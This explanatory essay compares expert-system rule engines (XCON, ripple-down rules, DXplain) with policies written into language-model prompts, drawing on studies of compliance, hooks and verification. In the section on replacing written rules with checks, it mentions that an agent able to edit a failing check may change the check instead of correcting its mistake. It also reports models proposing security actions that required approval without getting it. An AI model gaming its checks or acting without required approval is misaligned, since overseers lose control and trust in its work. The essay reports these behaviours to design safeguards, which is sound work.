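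After that test, people at Digital expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right soon. But from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong descriptions of components, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the data entered, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. If each order had at most one report, faults in the rules affected about 16% of orders, and about 8% were reported only because of a misunderstanding. McDermott attributed the disappointing result to XCON having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The problem reports covered new features and a rewritten program, so they don't show whether the corrections from the 1979 test had lasted.

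Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes, gives an accuracy of 95% to 98% by 1986, when XCON had processed 80,000 orders. The figure is second-hand and may not count errors the way the experts or the factory staff did. If it is roughly right, years of corrections made XCON dependable but did not eliminate its errors. Even a 2% error rate would mean 1,600 faulty configurations in 80,000 orders. McDermott had warned in 1981 that the program "will always make mistakes" and doubted that all its supporters at Digital had understood this.

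### Why a separate rule could change other results

XCON's performance was satisfactory in 1987, but Soloway and colleagues report that it was becoming harder to change. This seems to contradict McDermott's experience in 1980, when major new features required almost no change to existing rules. Compton, Ramadan and colleagues (1998), in *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, suggest how both can be true. People could add rules to these systems very easily, but the additions always affected the systems' existing performance. A new rule can change when other rules fire, even if their text stays the same.

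The shop's three rules are enough to produce the problem. Suppose the shop decides that members of its loyalty scheme may return goods late, and someone adds a fourth rule:

- Member: IF there is a late request AND the customer is a member, THEN replace "late request" with "refund issued".

This works for a member who has changed their mind. But if a member reports a defective kettle after 20 days, Warranty matches the late request and the defect, while Member matches the late request and the membership. Neither set of facts contains the other, so the preference for special cases does not determine which rule applies. The engine falls back on another strategy, such as preferring the rule that matches the most recent fact. Some members who would have received a warranty claim last week may now receive a refund, although nobody has changed the Warranty rule and whoever wrote the new rule was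 probably not thinking about defective products.

A new rule can also affect others by creating a fact that they depend on. If the shop adds a rule that marks requests for sale items as late after seven days, Decline and Warranty both begin to apply to sale items. In XCON, a changed fact near the start of an order could alter many later decisions, because an order took an average of 1,056 rule firings, and on average each rule could directly follow any of three others and lead to any of three more.

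XCON also had to do things in a certain order, which its rule language could not express directly. Its developers divided the work into subtasks, such as filling a cabinet or assigning power supplies, and gave rules conditions that held only during the right subtask. According to Neumann, they also used tricks over the years to make rules fire in the right sequence. Some rules served more than one situation, so a developer who wanted to change one could not be sure of its original purpose. Maintainers of instruction files have a similar difficulty when nobody has recorded why a rule exists.

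Digital responded by rewriting XCON in a new language, RIME, that made this hidden structure explicit. Developers assigned each rule to a subtask and could give the subtask a standard method. In simplified form, the method was to propose possible actions, eliminate unsuitable ones, apply one, and evaluate the result. Templates limited the kinds of rules developers could write. A maintainer could see from a rule's place in this structure what it was for and when it should fire. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version while Digital was still writing it, so they could judge only its potential to make maintenance easier, not how it held up under years of changes.

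### Corrections that stay where the mistake was

Researchers at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney had similar trouble maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid test results. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* traces the ripple-down rules method to those problems. The method limits what a new rule can affect, rather than making a large set of rules easier to understand.

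When the system gives a wrong answer, an expert adds a rule, and the software attaches it at the end of the sequence of rules that led to that answer. The system considers the new rule only when another case follows the same path. The software also stores the case that prompted the rule, known as a cornerstone case. Before accepting a later rule, the software checks that the rule would not change the answer for any cornerstone case that could reach it. Experts don't edit or delete a wrong rule but add an exception to it.

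The shop's refund policy could start as a tree with two rules:

- Decline: IF delivery was more than 14 days ago, THEN decline the refund.
    - Warranty, an exception to Decline: IF the product is defective, THEN open a warranty claim.

The cornerstone case for Decline is Anna, a member who changed her mind 45 days after delivery. The one for Warranty is a non-member whose kettle broke. Then Ben, also a member, changes his mind after 20 days. Decline applies to him, and the system then tries Warranty, which doesn't apply, so the answer is to decline. An employee objects that Ben should get a refund.

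The software will attach the correction after Warranty, so the system will try it only for late requests about products that aren't defective. The employee proposes "IF the customer is a member, THEN refund". Anna's is the only cornerstone case that can reach this position, and the proposed rule would give her a refund too. The software therefore shows the employee Anna's case and requires a feature that distinguishes Ben's case from hers. The employee adds the condition that delivery was no more than 30 days ago, and the software accepts the rule.

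| Case | Before the correction | First proposal | Accepted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben: member, day 20, changed his mind | Decline (wrong) | Refund | Refund |
| Anna: member, day 45, changed her mind | Decline | Refund (wrong) | Decline |
| Another member, day 20, defective kettle | Warranty claim | Warranty claim | Warranty claim |
| Not a member, day 20, changed their mind | Decline | Decline | Decline |

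In the ordinary rule engine, the outcome for the member with the defective kettle was uncertain. Now the member gets a warranty claim whatever the new rule contains. The rule's position guarantees this, so no test is necessary.

The cornerstone check gives weaker protection. A limit of 25 or 40 days would also have separated Ben from Anna, so the software would have accepted either, even though the two limits give different answers for members who return goods on day 28 or day 35. The check also relies on the stored answers being right. If the shop later allowed members 60 days, Anna's case would count against the correct new rule until someone updated her record. This would be a serious nuisance in a business like Digital's, where about half of the product knowledge changed each year.

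Keeping each correction in one place can also lead to repetition. If the shop had a separate branch for furniture, the rule for members would have no effect there, and an employee might have to add it again after another mistake. Compton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but cite several studies in which repetition was less common than expected.

A case can also need several answers, for example when a blood test shows two unrelated problems. For such tasks, the researchers developed a version that, when a rule applies, tries every exception to it instead of stopping at the first match. This means more cornerstone cases can reach a new rule. Compton and colleagues report that even when as many as 600 cases could reach one, experts had to look at only two or three. Each condition an expert adds to exclude one old case usually excludes many others.

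### Results from pathology laboratories

The first system in routine use was PEIRS, which wrote comments on blood tests and other chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A pathologist in training built almost all of it without a programmer's help, starting with about 200 rules and adding the rest while it was in use. PEIRS eventually had between 2,000 and 2,500 rules and covered about a quarter of chemical pathology. Each rule took about three minutes to add. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when it installed a new information system that could not exchange cases with it.

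Members of the same group later founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method to laboratories. Its software proposes a comment for each report, and a pathologist can edit the comment or add a rule. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2006) gives data from one laboratory where pathologists added more than 16,000 rules in 29 months while the system interpreted six million cases. Adding a rule took 77 seconds on average, which comes to about 340 hours in total, or 12 hours a month. Pathologists edited fewer than 1.5% of the reports.

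The 77 seconds cover only the last part of the work, because pathologists have usually noticed what is wrong with the comment, and which result should have led to a different one, before they open the rule editor. Setting up the system also takes effort, particularly connecting it to the laboratory's existing software. Still, the time per rule stayed short in a collection more than twice the size of XCON's, and doctors, not specialist programmers, added the rules.

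The laboratory divided its rules into several knowledge bases, and their results differed greatly:

| Knowledge base | Rules | Final share of reports edited | Edited reports per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,061 | 0.13% | About 1 |
| E′ | 9,307 | 4.81% | About 48 |

E′ had almost nine times as many rules as A, and pathologists edited its reports 37 times as often. The number of rules a system has accumulated is therefore no guide to its accuracy. The additional rules didn't necessarily do harm, because pathologists add a rule when they see a comment they would change, so a difficult subject produces both more rules and more edits. The overall rate was less than 1.5%, but at least one knowledge base had more than three times that rate.

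Edits are an imperfect measure of errors, as engineers' marks were for Anthropic's Code Review. A pathologist may rewrite a correct comment because another wording seems clearer, or leave a slightly wrong one alone when there are hundreds more to read. Comments that nobody reads also go unedited. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* cites figures from the company's website that, across its current customers, more than 80% of patient-specific reports go out without a person checking them. If the laboratory in the 2006 study also released some reports unread, the share of edited reports would understate the share with errors.

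The evidence also comes largely from people with a stake in the method. Compton, who helped invent ripple-down rules, owns a small share of Pacific Knowledge Systems, and the 2006 study describes that company's product. In all but one of the industrial applications that *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* lists, someone who had already worked with the method introduced it. The book's appendix includes a longer record from another knowledge base, which grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules to it in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. Maintenance did not become steadily more work as the rules accumulated, whereas at Digital it seems to have done so.

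Laboratory reports suit this method unusually well. The facts are mostly numbers with fixed names, an expert already looks at many of the results, and the comment on one patient's report doesn't affect the comment on the next. XCON, by contrast, had to make a thousand linked decisions about a single order. Compton and colleagues did extend ripple-down rules to a configuration task, choosing the components and conditions for a technique that separates chemicals in a sample. They describe the results as surprisingly good, but their system covered only one branch of that technique, and one of the world's experts supplied the corrections.

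## Rules in a prompt compared with rules in an engine

Suppose the shop's policy is to decline a refund more than 14 days after delivery unless the product is defective. In a prompt, that sentence is the rule. In an expert system's engine, the rule is a condition on two facts:

$$\text{decline} \iff \text{days} > 14 \,\wedge\, \neg\,\text{defective}$$

The order database holds the delivery date. Information about whether the product is defective usually comes from the customer's message, so a person or a program has to turn that message into a fact the engine can use.

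### One refund rule in both forms

| Question | Rule in a prompt | Rule in an engine |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule apply whenever its condition holds? | Usually; a team has to measure how often | Always, if the facts are right |
| What happens with unforeseen wording? | The model interprets it, often correctly | Nothing, until someone enters a fact |
| What settles a conflict between rules? | The model's reading on that occasion | A fixed procedure |
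| Is the stated reason the real cause? | Not necessarily | Yes, the trace lists the rules that fired |
| Can a team test a change on old cases? | Yes, with repeated runs | Yes, with one run per case |

A prompt handles unforeseen wording better than an engine does. A customer who writes "it hums but never boils" has described a defect without using the word, and a language model will usually recognise that. Until someone records the defect, an engine's response depends on its design. Many engines treat a missing fact as false, so the rule above would decline a refund for a broken kettle. The engine used in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) can leave a missing fact unknown, in which case the request would stay open until someone asked the customer.

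When a program resolves conflicts between rules by a fixed procedure, the outcome is predictable, though the outcome can still be wrong. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that corrects plans for responding to computer break-ins. One of its rules requires staff to collect evidence before they restore a machine, and another deletes any restoration that nobody has approved. Given a plan with only an unapproved restoration, the program first inserts the evidence step and then deletes the restoration, so only the evidence step remains. If it applied the rules in the opposite order, the plan would end up empty. A programmer can learn the order by reading the code, but can't look up how a model will weigh two conflicting rules in a prompt.

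A model's explanation of its decision is also generated text, so it may cite the 14-day limit when the answer came from an old help page in the context. The shop could test the explanation by changing only the delivery date and seeing whether the answer changes. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) describes a related test, in which researchers predict a model's answers from the safety rules it states and count the mismatches. An engine's trace doesn't need such a test, but it doesn't show whether the entered facts are correct.

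### Errors that an engine removes and errors that it keeps

A wrong decision about a refund can have three causes. The rule may be wrong, for example because the shop now allows 30 days. A fact may be wrong or missing, for example because nobody recorded a defect. Or the rule and the facts may be right, but the model fails to apply the rule correctly. A correct engine prevents only this last error. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) write that the engine their company sells guarantees that the rules run as written, but not that the people who wrote them found all the relevant law or translated it correctly.

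An engine can therefore do worse than a prompt if it gets inaccurate facts. Suppose a decision depends on three facts, and a model extracts each one correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three will be correct about 94% of the time. Some wrong facts wouldn't change the decision, so an engine with correct rules would be right at least 94% of the time. A model that read the whole message and decided correctly 97% of the time might be more accurate.

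### The same rules and the same facts

To measure how often a model fails to apply a rule, researchers have to give the model and the engine the same rules and facts. Simpson and colleagues did this for 225 cases in four areas: two requirements for British citizenship, an invented law on spacecraft crews, and an invented insurance policy for construction projects. The models received the text of the law and a list of facts about the applicant, such as age and flight hours. The engine received the same facts and a hand-checked formal version of the law.

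The best models made no mistakes on the citizenship rules. The spacecraft law was harder because its exceptions have exceptions. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence, unless they are 60 or older. That exemption doesn't cover orbital missions, but anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt in every case. As a formula, an applicant passes this part of the law if

$$\text{qualified} \,\vee\, (\text{age} \geq 60 \wedge \neg\,\text{orbital}) \,\vee\, \text{hours} \geq 1000$$

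A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence passes because the last condition is met. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, apparently treating the exemption for veterans as if it also depended on age. GPT-5.4 was right every time.

| System | Spacecraft cases correct, March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | 68 of 68 | 68 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | Not retested |
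| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 68 of 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 of 68 | Not retested |

The engine's perfect score is unsurprising because Simpson and colleagues used its own formal rules to decide which answers were correct, so the models' scores are more informative. In March, Opus 4.6 failed seven cases. When the researchers ran each of those ten more times, it got all 70 runs wrong, so taking a majority vote over several runs would not have helped. A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

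By April, six of the seven errors had disappeared, although the model's name and the prompt had not changed. Simpson and colleagues conclude that providers change models without notice, so a test result can go out of date. That is plausible, but a change in the test software could have had a similar effect. The team had already corrected GPT-5.3's score on a set of insurance cases from 27% to 64% after finding that its software had cut off some answers.

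By then the strongest models had caught up with the engine on the original cases, so the researchers wrote 20 harder ones about insurance. The engine and GPT-5.4 with a little reasoning got all 20 right, GPT-5.4 without reasoning and Sonnet 4.6 each got 19, and Opus 4.7 got 18. Such small differences could easily be due to chance, but three of the four model configurations failed the same case, which suggests that something about that case made it hard.

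A further test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks labeled outside the company. The engine was significantly more accurate than each of three models. The gap reached 41 percentage points on some tasks, but Simpson and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's largest deficits mostly to the prompt's format.

### The same policy, with facts still in text

In most businesses, the facts arrive in documents or messages. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) compared a prompt with an engine on facts in that form. The test was whether each of five real contracts complied with each of 95 guidelines from one company's policy on confidentiality agreements, a total of 475 decisions. The company's legal team had verified the correct answers.

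In the simplest version, GPT-4.1 read the guideline and the contract and decided. In the engine version, a model first turned each guideline into a logical formula and a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the contract gives more than ten days to confirm an oral disclosure in writing. GPT-4.1 then answered the questions from the relevant clauses, and a logic program applied the formula to the answers. The researchers ran every version ten times.

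| Version | Correct in a single run | Correct in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline in the prompt | 76.1% | 69.1% |
| Guideline and a more explicit rule in the prompt | 84.4% | 79.3% |
| Narrow questions, with an engine applying the rule | 93.4% | 92.1% |

Nearly half the improvement came from stating the rule more explicitly, which a team can do without an engine. The rest came from the engine version, which also looked up the relevant clauses and asked narrower questions, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of applying rules in code. Always answering "compliant" would have been more accurate than either prompt, at 86.5%, but would have missed every violation.

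Comparing single runs with all ten shows that most errors were not random. The plain prompt was right in all ten runs for 69.1% of decisions. If it had an independent 76.1% chance of being right on every run of every decision, that figure would have been 6.5%. The engine version gave the same answer in all ten runs for 97.0% of decisions and the right answer in all ten for 92.1%, so it gave the same wrong answer every time for 4.9%. Those errors could come from the formula or from how the model answered the questions.

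GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a stronger model narrows the gap. On 160 of the decisions, Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent with the original guidelines, got 85.0% right. The engine version with the older Sonnet 4.5 got 87.1% right, or about three more decisions.

Handschuh and colleagues found a similar limit to the engine's advantage in simulated intake interviews. In their combined system, rules chose each question, and models phrased it and interpreted the answer. The system handled all 770 interviews correctly. A model with the rules in its prompt did almost as well with up to 48 questions, getting at least 58 of 60 interviews right at each length. It got only 39 of 60 right at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96, and 45 of its 50 errors at those two lengths were unsafe. On a simple review of five documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs, cost less than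 half as much as the combined system and took a third of the time. The researchers developed the engine themselves, so their reports of cases where it brought no benefit are especially credible.

### When the written policy made violations more common

Barbieri and colleagues tested the same rules as prompt text and as code on 200 real security incidents at a financial institution. Two models each proposed a response plan from a list of five actions, two of which required approval. In half of the runs, the prompt also contained the policy, with one line per rule. A run counted as a violation if the plan included one of those two actions without approval.

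| Model | Violations without the policy text | Violations with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |

Barbieri and colleagues don't explain why the text made Sonnet's plans so much worse. The required format may have contributed, because it let a model list actions but not write conditions such as "restore this machine once a manager approves". Sonnet may have listed the action assuming that the analyst reading the plan would seek approval. Even so, a team that added the text without measuring the result would have believed it had reduced the problem.

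The checking program deleted all 466 unapproved actions, leaving no violations. This was inevitable because the same rules defined the violations and determined what the program deleted. The researchers also report that the program deleted nothing that matched what human analysts had done in the same incident. But 431 of the deletions were proposals to restore a machine, which could not have matched because that action never appears in the analysts' records. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written airline and retail policies into checks on an agent's actions, uses a fairer test. It counts violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, so a mistake in the checks can show up in the results. After an audit, the NOMOS researchers had to add two rules to the retail set, which suggests that handwritten rules also have gaps.

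### An expert system against ChatGPT and Gemini

The best-known recent comparison involving an expert system is between whole systems that use different knowledge. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) compared DXplain with ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. DXplain is a diagnostic program that their laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s. It links more than 6,100 clinical findings to over 2,680 diseases and ranks the diseases that best explain a patient's findings. Each system had to list 25 possible diagnoses for each of 36 difficult, unpublished cases.

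| Correct diagnosis on the list | DXplain | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without laboratory results | 20 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| With laboratory results | 26 of 36 | 23 of 36 | 21 of 36 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and both language models date from early 2024, so the ranking may well be different now. DXplain also had human help. Three physicians marked the findings in each case and two of the researchers translated these into the program's vocabulary, while ChatGPT and Gemini read the original text.

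Some of DXplain's misses came from faulty knowledge in a correct engine. Its profile of one blood disease lacked a relevant laboratory finding. In a case of a torn aorta, it counted the patient's three weeks of chest pain too heavily against the diagnosis. DXplain and the language models also failed on different cases. Across all versions of the test, DXplain listed the right diagnosis at least once for 27 of the 36 patients, and one or both of the language models did so for another six. A doctor using both kinds of system would therefore have seen the right diagnosis for 33 patients.

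### Replacing a written rule with a check

When an agent keeps breaking a rule, a team can often move that rule from the prompt into code. A linter suits a rule about the text of a program, such as a limit on line length. A test suits a rule about what a program does, although it covers only the inputs its author thought to include. A blocking hook suits a rule about the agent's actions, because it can stop an action before it happens. The agent must not be able to edit these checks, or it may change a failing check instead of correcting its mistake.

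The shop could put its 14-day limit into the function that pays refunds. The function would read the delivery date from the database and reject any late refund without a recorded defect, whatever the model had concluded from the conversation. It wouldn't stop the assistant from promising a refund in a message. The exception for defects would also be weaker than the limit if the assistant itself recorded whether a product was defective, because a persuasive customer could still get a late refund.

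*LEANGUARD* (2026) gives an idea of how much of a policy can move into such checks. It translates the customer-service policies of a simulated shop, airline and telephone company into 45 formal rules for the agents' 43 tools. The rules cover only the parts of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce, and two are stricter than the original policy. The paper measures task completion separately from compliance because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules.

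Some conditions cannot be written exactly as formal rules. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a language for policies that take account of an agent's earlier actions, gives the example of whether an email faithfully summarises a document. A reviewer agent could judge this, but the check would then rely on a model again.

When a check blocks something, its message affects whether the agent can recover. Handschuh and colleagues gave a model faulty rules to repair. It succeeded at the first request in five of ten runs when the message was "expected ';'", and in all ten when the message named the fix. Similarly, a refund function that returns "delivered 20 days ago; the limit is 14 unless a defect is recorded" is more useful to an agent than one that returns "denied".

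### Letting a model supply the facts

An engine can handle free text if a model first turns the text into facts. Handschuh and colleagues describe a version with a safeguard:

1. A rule asks the model for one fact, such as whether the product is defective.
2. The model returns a value and copies the words that support it.
3. Ordinary code checks that those words appear in the customer's message.
4. Another rule accepts or rejects the fact and records why.

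The check ensures that the quotation is real, but not that it supports the fact. A customer might write, "I thought it was broken, but I hadn't plugged it in." A model could quote "it was broken", pass the check and make the engine open a warranty claim. The check can also reject correct facts. With a small open model that often copied quotations inaccurately, the combined system extracted 45% of values correctly, compared with 60% for the model alone.

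Combining a model with a rule engine is most useful when an answer depends on many documents. Handschuh and colleagues asked questions about 100 business agreements spread over 376 documents. A model working alone with little reasoning answered questions about single agreements correctly but failed all six that required a complete list. When the model extracted the facts and rules compiled the lists, all ten test questions were answered correctly. Extraction was a one-time cost of 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so the combined system becomes cheaper after about 36 questions if running the rules costs almost nothing.

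### Letting a model write the rules

A model can also translate a written policy into rules for an engine. This happens once, before any customer is involved, so people have time to review the rules. The translation is also fairly repeatable. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) reports five attempts to extract rules from 90 paragraphs of a lending policy. The attempts produced 37 different rules, of which 33 appeared every time, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. This is evidence that the extraction is consistent, but not that it is accurate, because a model can make the same mistake in all five attempts.

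Handschuh and colleagues tested rules drafted by a model against cases hidden from the model. Given the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt", the model wrote a rule that passed all six cases in each of five runs, though in two runs it first had to correct a syntax error. The checking program also reports any case that passed before a change and fails after it, much like the cornerstone check in ripple-down rules. The program can only find errors that a case covers. If no case involved a claim of exactly 500 francs, a rule that required a receipt for claims of 500 francs or more would pass.

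A verifier can do better than a set of cases when it has a complete description of the situations that can arise. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had models write ordered rule lists for simulated robots and games. In one task, a robot must visit three places on a grid in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. A rule might allow any move that brings the robot closer to its goal, doesn't hit a wall and can't slip into the obstacle's path. The first rule in the list that permits a move decides what the robot may do.

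The rules can permit several moves at once, so the verifier, a program called PRISM, considers the worst possible choice among them. For the requirement to reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.8, it checks that

$$\min_{\sigma} \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}(\text{reach the goal}) \geq 0.8$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over every way of choosing among the permitted moves. In one example, a list reached 0.793 on a new map and failed. The model then wrote another list that reached 0.822. When a list fails, the model learns where on the map the failure is likely to begin and which rule applied there, but not the best move. The software also tries small edits, such as deleting a rule or adding a condition.

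| Method | Unseen random grids verified | Unseen grids with a shared layout verified |
|---|---|---|
| First list from Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | 43.1% |
| New attempts without feedback | 77.0% | 75.0% |
| Revision with the verifier's feedback | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 60.2% |

These percentages show how often a list met every requirement on a map the model had not seen, including maps much larger than those it had written the list for. They are not the robot's success rates. The software verifies a list on each new map before using it, and by default postpones the task if no list passes. Verification took a median of 2.7 seconds. On the long Pac-Man games, no method produced a list that passed. That was a hard test, since at one of the two lengths even perfect play would have met the limit by only 0.009.

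The guarantee applies to the simulated grid. If a real robot slipped more often than the description specifies, its chance of reaching the goal could fall below 0.8 even with a verified list. People also wrote the vocabulary for each task, including terms such as "closer" and "risky". When Arya and colleagues gave a conventional learning method the same vocabulary, its success rate on random grids rose from 1.2% to 57.7%. Much of the success therefore depends on this human work.

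The shop could verify its refund rules in a similar way, without probabilities. With 61 possible values for the number of days (0 to 60) and two yes-or-no facts, defective and member, there are only 244 combinations. A program could quickly check that the rules never decline a refund for a defective product. It could not do the same for customers' messages, because nobody can list every possible message and what it means.

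### Cornerstone cases for a prompt

A team could test policies that exist only as sentences in a prompt by storing the case behind each correction, as ripple-down rules do, and rerunning every case whenever someone edits the prompt. Each stored case would need the full conversation, the documents the model had retrieved and the correct decision. Comparing decisions (refund, decline or warranty claim) is easier than comparing wording. Handschuh and colleagues list prompt-only policies among their design mistakes, partly because "nothing can test" them, but that claim is too strong.

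In a ripple-down rules system, a new rule can affect only the cases that reach its position, while a new sentence in a prompt can affect the answer in any case where the model reads it. Limiting a prompt rule's scope restores some of the protection against unintended changes. If a rule loads only in conversations about returns, the context of every other conversation stays the same, and the team can skip those cases when testing the rule.

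The other difference is that one correct answer from an engine settles a case, but one correct answer from a model does not. As with Microsoft's 74 clean exposures, correct answers only put a ceiling on the error rate, and lowering that ceiling takes many runs (the figures are for 95% confidence):

| Error rate to rule out | Clean runs for each case | Runs for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 |
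| 5% | 59 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 |

Ripple-down systems reject any change that alters the result for a stored case. Applied to prompts, this rule would also block harmless edits. If the model gets each of 100 cases wrong 2% of the time, at least one case will fail in 87% of full test runs, even when nothing has changed. The team would have to compare failure rates before and after the edit.

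A smaller test could still catch much of the damage. The errors recorded by Malik and colleagues and by Simpson and colleagues mostly came back on every run, and a handful of runs will reveal an edit that breaks a case this consistently. Running each of the 100 cases ten times before and after an edit would reveal any case that had gone from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. It would also have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the overall error rate from 2% to a little over 4%. A case that began to fail one time in 20 would probably go undetected. The team would also have to repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model, which may happen without an announcement. An engine gives the same answers until someone changes its rules, facts or code.
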